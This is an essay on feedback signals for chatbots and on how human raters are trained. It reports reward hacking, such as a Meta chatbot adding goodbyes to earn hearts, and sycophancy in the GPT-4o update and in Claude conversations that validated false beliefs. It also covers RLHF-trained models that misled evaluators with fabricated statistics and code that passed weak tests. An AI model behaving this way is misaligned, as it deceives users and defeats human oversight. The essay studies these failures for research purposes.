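Silver and Sutton include "likes" in a long list of possible grounded signals, along with sales, exam results and energy consumption. Whether a like belongs there depends on the request. If a user asks for a joke or a bedtime story, the main purpose of the answer is their enjoyment, and a heart is a fair measure of it. If they ask about a drug dose, their reaction to the text is weak evidence of the outcome. Silver and Sutton sketch a learned reward function that selects signals to suit the user's goal, such as heart rate, sleep and steps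 for someone who wants to get fitter. The user's satisfaction serves to correct that selection, so they are not proposing to reward a system for likes alone.

### Meta's heart classifier

Users of Meta's chatbot can hold a finger on a response and choose a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. Before settling on hearts, Han and colleagues tested how first-day hearts and thumbs correlated with a user still being active in the second week. They controlled for other signs of interest, such as the number of prompts on the first day. A 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. For thumbs-up the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower.

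These differences are modest. In a group where half the users stay, 8% higher odds of staying would raise the share to about 52%. People who already enjoy the chatbot may also be more likely both to tap and to return, so the figures don't show that getting more hearts would make users more likely to stay.

At the natural rate, a million messages would contain only about a thousand hearts. Han and colleagues therefore oversampled them, so that 100,000 of their million training examples had one. Each example consists of a response and up to ten turns of the conversation before it. The classifier, built on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, estimates the probability $p$ of a heart. Training adjusts it to minimise

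$$-\big[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

where $y$ is 1 if the response received a heart and 0 if it did not. An estimate of 10% costs 2.30 if a heart did follow and only 0.11 if none did.

A zero in this data means only that the user didn't tap. Training treats all zeros alike, whether the user disliked the answer, liked it and moved on, or never discovered that holding a finger on the text brings up a heart.

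On 5,000 later conversations, the classifier had an AUC of 0.85, so it would score a randomly chosen response with a heart above a randomly chosen one without a heart 85% of the time. Hearts cluster in certain kinds of conversation, including companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Because the classifier's input includes the conversation, its score may be partly due to recognising these kinds of conversation rather than judging the responses. To train a chatbot, however, it has to identify which of several responses to the same message is best.

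Han and colleagues tested this on a public dataset of paired responses from Anthropic. They randomly kept one response from each pair, labelled it "accepted" or "rejected", and trained a classifier on these single responses. It ranked pairs only about 3% less accurately than a reward model trained on whole pairs. This is encouraging, but the test was easier than learning from real one-tap reactions. Every label came from someone who had compared two responses to the same prompt, whereas a heart comes from someone who saw one response and chose to react.

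### Predicting hearts and measuring quality

The classifier was most impressive when used to score whole models. Han and colleagues took ten versions of the chatbot that they had not trained to earn hearts, had each answer the same 10,000 prompts, and averaged the classifier's scores for each version. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often real users gave hearts when they tried each version. With only ten models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.80 to 0.99, but even a correlation of 0.80 would be useful to a company that wants to know how users will react to a new model before releasing it.

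However, this correlation is between predicted hearts and actual hearts. If users gave hearts to every chatbot that promised them a refund, a perfect classifier would predict those hearts, and the correlation would be 1. To find out whether hearts reflect quality, a researcher would have to compare them with an independent measure, such as fact-checkers' verdicts on the same answers.

The closest thing to such a comparison in Han and colleagues' paper is discouraging. Some of the hearted responses they read were factual answers that users perceived as correct. Yet the classifier was poor at telling factual from non-factual responses, and they concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. One would expect this if users can't check most facts. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using the score in release decisions only alongside separate checks of factuality, helpfulness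 and safety.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues then trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters on three rewards at once. The helpfulness and safety rewards came from expert annotators' judgments and had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The heart score had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, so the annotators' judgments still counted most, even though the project began as a criticism of annotators. In each round, the model wrote four responses to a prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the model trained on that one.

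Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of heart score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

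Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one, with 95% confidence intervals of about 1% to 19% and 19% to 37%. These intervals are probably too narrow because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, even though one enthusiastic user can send dozens of prompts and leave a heart on many of the answers. If the calculation allowed for this, the interval for the smaller increase might include zero.

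The reported losses in helpfulness, 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, mean little because only the gaps between Bradley–Terry scores can be interpreted. The aggressive version scores 0.25 below the baseline, which means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. They would prefer it to the moderate version's answer about 52% of the time. Over many comparisons, annotators would notice the aggressive version's loss but might well miss the moderate version's.

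The aggressive version also started saying goodbye to users. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, because users often gave hearts as they were leaving. The classifier learned to score farewells highly, and the chatbot learned to produce them, with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye each time. This is a clear example of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score through a feature that merely accompanies what the developer wanted. Contented users and warm goodbyes often occur together, but users don't become content because the chatbot cuts the conversation short. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

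But the farewells can explain only a small part of the extra hearts. Their share of all responses rose by about 2 percentage points. If each was twice as likely as an average response to earn a heart, they would have raised the total number of hearts by about 2%, not 28%. Most of the increase probably came from a general change in tone. Han and colleagues found the responses more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and the biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. A developer can easily spot and correct a chatbot that keeps saying goodbye, but slightly too much cheerfulness in every answer is harder to notice, and harder to call a fault because the users who tapped evidently liked it.

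Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only for responses that already score well on helpfulness. This should stop the unwanted goodbyes. It would do less to prevent pleasant falsehoods if the annotators behind the helpfulness score had also failed to check the facts.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, and withdrew the update within days. The model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a frank account of how the update came to be released, reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

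OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, and this update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. Before the release, the new model did well in automated evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users received it while others kept the old one. But some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, which OpenAI's release checks did not test for. OpenAI gave the users' favourable reactions priority over the testers' unease and released the update.

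The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and other signals that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI is more certain about the failures in its review than about the cause in training. It states as fact that it had no test for sycophancy, that some testers had misgivings, and that it released the model because of the users' positive signals, a decision it calls "the wrong call". It presents its explanation of the sycophancy as an early assessment. Several changes, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial but may have made the model more sycophantic in combination. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward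 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data likely amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, was less cautious and said that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model overly supportive. The later account doesn't claim to prove that training on thumbs produces flattery, though people often cite the episode as proof. To measure how much the thumbs signal contributed, OpenAI would have had to train the same update without it, and neither account reports such a comparison.

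OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the company was checking the model partly with the same kind of signal it had just trained it on. If users give agreeable answers more thumbs-ups, training on those ratings makes a model more agreeable, and a test that counts thumbs will then show this as an improvement, however many users take part.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planning an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback. It also committed to blocking releases over problems with deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good, and to giving hands-on testers more say. In signal detection terms, it lowered its threshold for objecting. Whether this also improves its sensitivity depends on how often expert intuition is right. One correct hunch isn't enough to show that, and nobody has published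 how often testers felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine.

### How people rate flattering answers

Experiments give better evidence that people reward flattery than the GPT-4o episode does. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing cases in which the forum had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not. Each of 804 participants imagined being the writer and read an AI answer that either endorsed the writer's behaviour or agreed with the forum. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not.

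In both experiments, people rated the quality of the sycophantic answers about 9% higher, or roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. But it made them surer that they had been right (by 62% in the imagined dilemmas and 25% in the real conflicts) and less willing to apologise or make amends (by 28% and 10%).

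Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added an experiment with 801 people when they published the work in *Science* under the same title. Half the participants believed that the advice came from a human, but this made no significant difference to its effect on their judgment. In the earlier experiment, it also didn't matter whether the answer was warm or machine-like. The endorsement itself seems to have changed people's minds, so merely toning down a chatbot's enthusiasm would probably not have solved the problem.

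Half a point is a small difference in any one rating, but a training process that compares millions of answers can amplify even a small advantage if it is consistent. The experiments are limited evidence about thumbs for two reasons. Every participant rated quality in a questionnaire, including people who would never tap a button. And in the live experiment, only the participants knew the facts of their own conflicts, so some of those who came away surer of themselves may have been in the right.

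### Approval of Claude's riskier conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a similar pattern in real reactions to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They studied conversations that could disempower users by leading them towards false beliefs, value judgments that aren't really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. In severe cases, Claude confirmed users' theories that they were under surveillance, or wrote entire exchanges with a romantic interest for them to send. The potential for severely distorted beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 (0.076%) of 1.5 million randomly sampled conversations from December 2025.

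The approval figures come from a separate sample of 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumb between October 2024 and November 2025. A smaller Claude model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. For all three kinds, the share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential.

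Sharma and colleagues plot this difference but don't state its size. It can't exceed about 20 percentage points, because the baseline is close to 80%. Timing may explain some of it. The monthly share of thumbs-up rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and conversations with disempowerment potential became more common over the same period. The flagged conversations therefore come disproportionately from months when users rated Claude more favorably overall. If all of them had come from the months with the highest ratings, timing alone would have put them 3.9 points above the baseline. The researchers found the same pattern within each subject area, so a change in topics is unlikely to explain it, but comparing conversations within each month would be a useful check.

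The classifier adds some uncertainty. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Severe cases are very rare in ordinary traffic, so a classifier that labelled everything "mild" would meet it. The category is also broader than its name suggests. In one of the paper's invented examples, a user who hasn't eaten by 1 p.m. and can't think straight asks Claude to decide what they should do next. The answer graded as disempowering firmly tells them to go and eat something, which a user could reasonably give a thumbs-up.

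Among users who seemed to have acted on what Claude told them, approval fell well below the baseline when conversations showed signs that they had sent a message or adopted a judgment that wasn't really theirs. This is partly true by definition, since the signs included expressions of regret ("it wasn't me"). But users who had adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, still approved more than average. Someone whose message is badly received has a reason to reconsider the advice, while someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy may never find such a reason and so remain grateful for the answer.

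Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to select the best of up to 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering behaviour. This barely changed the rate of such behaviour. A reward model with broader aims thus seems to avoid most of the bias in raw thumbs ratings, but to do little to reduce the behaviour.

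### Who reacts and who stays silent

All these figures depend on who chooses to tap. Anthropic, in its own summary of the Claude research, cautions that people who leave ratings may not be typical and that their ratings probably over-represent very good and very bad conversations. Suppose that a share $s$ of users are satisfied, that satisfied users tap with probability $a$, and that dissatisfied users tap with probability $b$. Then

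$$\text{share of thumbs-up} = \frac{s\,a}{s\,a + (1-s)\,b}$$

If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to tap, 80% thumbs-up means that 80% of users are satisfied. If dissatisfied users are twice as likely to tap, 89% are satisfied. If satisfied users are four times as likely to tap, only 50% are. A developer can't tell from the taps alone which of these is true, and has to ask a random sample of users or have experts judge a random sample of answers.

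The way people can respond also affects how much of their feedback is positive. Written criticism outnumbered praise by about ten to one in the conversations Don-Yehiya and colleagues studied, while thumbs-ups on Claude outnumber thumbs-downs four to one. The two cases involve different chatbots and users, but the incentives also differ, since a thumbs-down, unlike a written correction, usually gets the user nothing.

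Selection also weakens Meta's case against annotators. A small group of annotators may have different priorities from the public, but so may the people who give hearts, which 0.1% of messages receive. They react most in emotional and personal conversations. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula or a refund rule will usually leave without reacting, so a chatbot trained on hearts learns little from such users beyond the fact that their questions rarely lead to hearts.

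The mix of people who react can also change over time. Conversations about software made up a shrinking share of Claude's rated conversations. Sharma and colleagues suggest that programmers may have had fewer failures to report because the models improved. A company that saw a growing share of personal and emotional conversations among those rated could easily conclude that its users had changed, even if programmers were only complaining less about code.

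### Asking later

One remedy is to wait before asking users for feedback. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI announced that it was revising its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it gave no method or results. Han and colleagues name retention and trust as signals to explore in future.

Collecting feedback later won't by itself remove the bias towards flattery. Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more inclined to return to it, so a developer who replaced hearts with measures of trust or retention could still reward flattery. Asking people a month later whether they were satisfied would not help much if they still believed what the chatbot had told them.

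Asking the user later is more useful when they have learned something since. People who regretted sending a message that Claude had written could have reported their regret the next day, but not when they tapped. The passenger will know within a few weeks whether the airline has paid the refund, and the chatbot could ask about it then. The passenger can answer correctly without knowing the rules or having any opinion of the chatbot.

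## How overseers are trained and what training improves

A passenger can report within a few weeks whether the airline paid, but a developer who wants to check the chatbot's refund rule before release needs people who can judge whether it is correct, and usually has to train them.

"Training" can refer to at least four kinds of preparation. A project could select people who already do well on a test of spotting false claims. It could teach overseers its criteria, for instance that an answer with one wrong condition fails on factuality. It could teach them the subject, in this case the refund rules. Or it could have them judge practice answers and tell them after each one whether they were right. Only the last three aim to improve people's judgment. A researcher who does all four at once can't tell which worked.

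### Trials of short courses

Most controlled trials of evaluator training teach people to tell AI-generated images, usually faces, from photographs. Randomised trials on catching factual or reasoning errors in AI answers are very rare, even in 2025 and 2026. The image trials have undisputed answer keys, so researchers can work out whether training changed sensitivity, response threshold or both.

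In an influential early study, *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked online workers whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or from GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. The 390 workers who had no training were right 49.9% of the time. Other workers first took one of three short lessons. Accuracy was 52% after written advice on what to look for, 55% after three practice texts with answers and explanations, and 53% after practice with pairs of human and machine texts. Only the 55% was significantly better than no training, and that improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately.

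Some of that improvement came with a greater willingness to call texts machine-written. Untrained workers did so for 35% of the texts, and workers who had seen the practice texts did so for 44%. If half the texts came from GPT-3, the share of GPT-3 texts correctly identified rose from about 35% to 49%, while the share of human texts wrongly called machine-written rose from 35% to 39%. Confidence rose more than accuracy, with the share of "definitely" answers going from 50% to 65%. The comparison was not randomised, and the practice group earned $1.75 instead of $1.25, which may have made them more careful.

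People seem to learn more from long experience than from three examples. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, found that the majority vote of five such users was wrong on only one of 300 articles. None of the five had taken a course in detection.

In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 184 participants to either a lesson on the flaws of generated faces or a coffee break. Participants judged 16 faces before and 16 more after. Afterwards, the trained group correctly identified 79% of the generated faces, compared with 58% for the control group, but only 63% of the real faces, compared with 78%. Overall accuracy was 71.1% with the lesson and 68.3% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant,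 so the lesson mostly made people more likely to call any face generated.

The lesson that Kamali and colleagues gave to US intelligence analysts raised sensitivity without a significant shift in threshold. They report a 9-percentage-point gain in accuracy and attribute it to better judgment of real photographs, but their figures imply a smaller gain, mostly on AI-generated images. Half the analysts judged image set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other half did the reverse, so the fair comparison is between the same images with and without the lesson. Accuracy rose from 72% to 78% on set A and from 68% to 73% on set B. By the same comparison, it rose by about 8 points on AI-generated images and 3 on photographs. The 9-point figure comes from a regression term that, in this design, reflects how much the two sets differ in difficulty. Every analyst took the lesson, so practice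 may explain part of the gain, although Rehman and colleagues' control group hardly improved with practice.

*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared teaching people to spot AI-generated faces with selecting super-recognisers, people who score far above average on face-recognition tests. A five-minute lesson pointed out flaws such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, then gave feedback on ten practice faces. Without the lesson, super-recognisers' sensitivity was about 0.5 higher than that of ordinary participants. The lesson raised sensitivity by about 0.4 for ordinary participants and 0.7 for super-recognisers, a difference that could be due to chance. Selection therefore helped roughly as much as teaching, and the two benefits added together.

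Each arrow in this table goes from the result for people without the lesson to the result for people with it. The sensitivities and thresholds for Clark and colleagues and for Rehman and colleagues are approximate because they are calculated from their published averages.

| Study | AI-generated items caught | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, practice texts | 35% → 49% | 0.00 → 0.25 | 0.37 → 0.14 |
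| Rehman and colleagues | 58% → 79% | 0.99 → 1.15 | 0.29 → −0.24 |
| Kamali and colleagues | 78% → 86% | up 0.36 | down 0.12 (not significant) |
| Gray and colleagues, ordinary participants | 31% → 51% | −0.49 → −0.07 | 0.34 → 0.00 |
| Gray and colleagues, super-recognisers | 41% → 64% | 0.02 → 0.74 | 0.32 → −0.02 |

Gray and colleagues also ran a test in which people picked the generated face from a pair, so a general tendency to call faces fake could not raise their scores. Ordinary participants who had the lesson scored 48%, compared with 42% for those who had not, and super-recognisers scored 64% compared with 54%. However, the researchers recruited the trained and untrained groups separately instead of assigning people at random. In the single-face test, trained people also took nearly twice as long over each face, so some of the gain may come from thinking longer.

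### Correcting a misleading impression

The negative sensitivities in the table mean that ordinary participants were more likely to answer "fake" for a real face than for a fake one, as were the participants in Moshel and colleagues' EEG study. If the untrained group had reversed every answer, their sensitivity would have been +0.49, well above the trained group's −0.07.

Two newer courses try to correct the misreading itself. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* describes four preregistered experiments with 661 people on DISCERN-AI, which combines instruction with practice. The course takes 15 to 20 minutes, according to the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026). Trainees learn that people tend to trust proportionate, familiar-looking faces, although these qualities suggest that a face is AI-generated. The course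 raised people's performance from below chance to above it, with more hits and fewer false alarms, and it still helped in a surprise test 20 days later. Computer models that used the same cues were 94% accurate, more accurate than the trainees, so the trainees were not making full use of the cues.

In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) directed people's attention to their overall impressions of faces without telling them how to use those impressions. All 45 participants improved, and average accuracy nearly doubled. Average accuracy must have started at around 50% or lower, and people who start below chance can gain a lot by learning what their impressions mean. A separate group took the test twice without training, and the results showed that practice did not explain the gain. The researchers also replicated the result online, which suggests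 that the training could reach many people.

These results are encouraging, but both courses depend on how particular generators draw faces. Reviewers of chatbot answers may be similarly misled, for example into thinking that a fluent and confident answer is probably correct, but nobody has shown that a short course can correct this impression.

### Selected people and trained people under time pressure

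How much time a judge needs may depend on whether they were selected for their skill or trained in it. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compares super-recognisers with forensic examiners, who learn to compare two faces feature by feature. On a test of whether two photographs show the same person, super-recognisers did well after seeing the faces for two seconds. The examiners' skill appeared only when they had enough time to use their method.

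With enough time, super-recognisers and examiners can be about equally good. In *Selecting police super-recognisers*, strictly selected super-recognisers were about as accurate as examiners at matching selfies to passport photographs, while a group chosen by looser standards did worse. The strictly selected group was small, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. If fact-checkers resemble examiners, a manager who trains them to check each claim against a source but then gives them thirty seconds per answer will lose most of the benefit of the training.

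### Preparing evaluators for a large project

Companies that hire people to rate chatbot answers need hundreds of thousands of consistent judgments, so they use a longer process than the trials do, though few projects use every step. It usually starts with a selection test. Those who pass read the criteria and worked examples, then attend a calibration session, where they score the same answers and discuss their differences. During the work, managers mix in hidden items with known answers, give raters feedback, settle disagreements (adjudication) and remove people who do poorly.

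SciArena is a site where researchers vote on AI-written answers to questions about the scientific literature. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 102 researchers for its first phase. Each had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had used AI literature tools before. A team member then taught them the task in a one-hour session.

To check the votes, the team had a second expert from a similar field judge 400 of the same answer pairs. The two experts agreed on 82% of them, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.76. Agreement was lowest in the humanities and social sciences, at 78%, and highest in healthcare, at 87%. When researchers judged their own earlier pairs again after at least two weeks, they made the same choice 94% of the time (kappa 0.91).

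Wu left this kind of retest to future work after the choice-blindness experiment. If the researchers did not simply remember their votes, most of their disagreements with each other came from stable differences in what they valued or knew, not from carelessness. The retest does not show that the one-hour session made them consistent, because nobody tested similar researchers who had skipped it.

Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) used a stricter process in *Help Me Write a Story*. They asked 64 fluent English speakers to evaluate AI-written advice on short stories, many of which the researchers had deliberately damaged, for instance by deleting a sentence. The annotators completed a tutorial with detailed instructions and examples, then had to pass a quiz on three stories that experts had already annotated. They wrote their own advice on each story before seeing the AI's, which encouraged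 them to read carefully. A typical item took them 82 seconds.

After each batch, the researchers checked how often each annotator agreed with the others and how long each took. They graded by hand the work of anyone whose results were unusual, removed those who failed, and had other people redo about 360 responses, roughly 6% of the total. This process selected annotators by quiz and removal and taught them the criteria, but it did not make them better at writing stories.

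Agreement varied widely from question to question. Average similarity runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that two annotators gave the same answer. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

| Question about the AI's advice | Average similarity | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Does it call the story perfect or suggest changes? | 0.99 | 0.95 |
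| Is it specific to this story? | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Is it advice about the story at all? | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Would following it improve the story? | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Does it address the damage the researchers did? | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Would it fix the story's biggest problem? | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| If it calls the story perfect, is that right? | 0.58 | 0.15 |

The third row shows why correcting for chance is useful. Nearly all the AI's responses were advice about the story, so annotators who answered "yes" without reading would have agreed almost every time. The observed disagreement was low, at 0.05, but that is still about half of what chance would produce. In the last row, annotators who had all passed the same quiz agreed little better than chance on whether a story needed work. Rashkin and colleagues suggest that the question is partly a matter of taste, and more training would probably not settle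 it.

A three-story quiz also screens people only roughly. If each story counted as one right-or-wrong item, a rater who was right 70% of the time would get all three right 34% of the time, and one who was right 90% of the time would do so 73% of the time. Twenty hidden items with a pass mark of 16 would work much better, passing the weaker rater 24% of the time and the stronger one 96%. Because the items are hidden, raters also can't save their effort for the test.

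*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) added continuing feedback. In 47 language varieties, native speakers who had passed screening tests and read rubrics with examples rated how natural and locally appropriate chatbot answers were. One or two expert annotators per language gave the others feedback and supplied reference answers for some items. Agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.84, although fluency and tone may be easier to agree on than the biggest problem in a story.

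These three projects used selection, criteria and, in one case, feedback, but none compared its trained raters with similar people who had no preparation. The face trials did compare trained and untrained people, but judging whether a face is real or generated needs no rubric, so they tested teaching the subject and giving practice. Rating projects rely most on teaching written criteria, which therefore has the least evidence from controlled comparisons. Whitehouse and colleagues compared AI judges with and without rubrics. Rubrics raised the judges' accuracy in picking the better answer by an average of 2.5 percentage points when they scored answers singly, and by about one point when they saw two answers together. People may respond to a rubric quite differently.

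### How training can teach everyone the same mistake

Training can raise agreement among raters by giving them all the same false belief, yet projects usually offer a high agreement rate as evidence that their raters are good. Suppose a project has 100 answers to check, ten of them about refunds, and each rater is independently right 70% of the time. The project then runs a course that teaches everything well except refunds, because its author wrongly believes that every delay qualifies for one.

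| | Agreement between two raters | Accuracy of each rater |
|---|---|---|
| 90 other answers | 58% → 82% | 70% → 90% |
| 10 refund answers | 58% → 90.5% | 70% → 5% |
| All 100 answers | 58% → 83% | 70% → 81.5% |

Agreement and overall accuracy both rise, which makes the course look successful even though the raters now agree most about the answers they nearly always get wrong. The project's quality checks would make this worse. If the same author wrote the hidden items used in those checks, a rater who knew the law would fail the ones about refunds, and the project might remove that rater and have others redo the work.

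In Clark and colleagues' study, workers who read the written advice agreed with each other about stories more than any other group did (alpha 0.11, compared with 0.03 without training), but their accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. Among workers given practice texts, agreement was lower (alpha 0.06) and accuracy was 57%.

In a course on spotting generated faces, Rehman and colleagues taught people that an asymmetrical or disproportionate face, or unnaturally smooth skin, might be a sign of a generated image. The University of Southampton course teaches that well-proportioned faces are the suspicious ones and that smooth skin is not a useful cue. Both studies used faces from StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020, although Rehman and colleagues also used a second generator. A badly distorted face may well be generated, so the two lessons are not strictly contradictory, but they conflict for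 most ordinary faces. Each course would probably make its graduates agree with one another more than before, but at least one group may be agreeing on a poor cue.

As a safeguard, a project can test raters on some items whose answers do not come from its own trainers. For the refund rule, these could be claims that airlines have already paid or refused.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

Practice sometimes teaches people to sense a problem before they can explain it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied firefighters' quick decisions, agreed on two conditions for trusting such intuition. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict what happens, and the person must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, unlike people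 who make long-range political forecasts. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence in an intuition is not good evidence that it is right.

Programmers who review AI-written code come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Many bugs follow familiar patterns, and a test can show within minutes whether a suspicion was right. A rater who checks travel advice also works with regular enough rules, but usually doesn't learn whether a verdict was correct. After ten years, the rater may be faster and more confident but only slightly more accurate.

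AI systems also change, which weakens the first condition. Super-recognisers in earlier research did better than chance on faces from StyleGAN2, but the untrained super-recognisers in Gray and colleagues' study scored at chance on faces from its successor, StyleGAN3. Dawel's team gives a similar reason for not teaching people to look for flaws such as a sixth finger or odd earrings. Generators are getting too good to leave such flaws, and fraudsters can avoid the pictures that have them (Australian National University, *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud*, 2026).

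People who test models before release have even less opportunity to learn which of their hunches to trust, because major releases are few, each model differs from the last, and the consequences may take months to appear. Even the OpenAI testers who were right about the GPT-4o update could learn little from that one case. A company could help by having testers record their hunches about every candidate model and later comparing them with what users experienced.

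Developers can give overseers immediate feedback by planting errors and revealing them right after each judgment. But *You shall not pass*, a study of people checking identity documents among which fakes were rare, concludes that feedback improves face matching only in some circumstances, and that training programmes often assume that it helps. Practice can also leave people overconfident. In Clark and colleagues' study, the practice texts raised participants' "definitely" answers by about 14 percentage points and accuracy by only 5, whereas Dawel and colleagues' participants became better at knowing when they were right. Developers should therefore check trainees' confidence against their results.

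### Irving and Askell's proposal

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that developers should study human judges as carefully as they study models. They focused mainly on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which has the better case. If the judge is poor, training on the judge's verdicts will reward whatever persuades poor judges. Irving and Askell proposed starting with experiments in which people played the debaters, because testing how well humans judge didn't require a powerful AI system.

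They asked whether researchers could tell good judges from bad ones, whether people who judge well in one subject also judge well in others, and which kinds of practice or instruction help. Gray and colleagues' results partly answer these questions for faces. Researchers can identify people with an advantage in advance and then improve their performance further. The questions remain largely open for arguments and long answers.

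Irving and Askell also saw that good judges are harder to select when nobody knows the right answer, because a project can't hide test items without an answer key. They suggested comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, or of people who had more time to think. The refund raters who had all learned the same false rule would do well on the first comparison. The second could expose their mistake if someone used the extra time to look up the law, but not if everyone just reread the same training notes.

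## Where careful human judgment still fails

Anyone with enough time can check what an AI says about a refund rule, because the rule is short and public. It is harder to check an AI's answer about a long document or a medical question, or a purchase that took a program dozens of steps on a website. Researchers have given people time, sources and AI assistance to judge such outputs. Few of these people had training in the subject or in evaluating AI, so their failures mostly show the limits of deliberation rather than of training.

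### Persuasive answers and short deadlines

A model trained on human approval could learn to give better answers or only more convincing ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested which happens under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They recruited 35 freelancers who were experienced readers to judge answers to questions about long passages, and ten engineering and computer science students who knew Python to judge programs. All the judges practised with the software on warm-up examples, which is much less preparation than a course in evaluation. They had three minutes for each answer or ten for each program.

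Each arrow goes from the model before this training to the model after it.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs that people accepted | All judgments that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's judgments of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, votes from Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests for each problem | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

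The models became hardly any more accurate, but people accepted their wrong outputs more often, by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions with the first reward and by 18.3 points on programming.

The evaluators worked at least as hard after the model was trained as before. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which take more than 15 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. In three minutes, an evaluator could read about a fifth of the passage and had to depend on the model's argument for much of the rest.

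After training, the model produced more consistent arguments for its wrong answers and more believable false evidence. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about open-access publishing because of fabricated statistics. Some of its wrong programs passed all three to five tests a student had written, whereas the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The programs were also harder to read, so the students depended more on their tests.

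Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in how Wen and colleagues trained the models. The software cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward plausible arguments but could not recognise correct ones.

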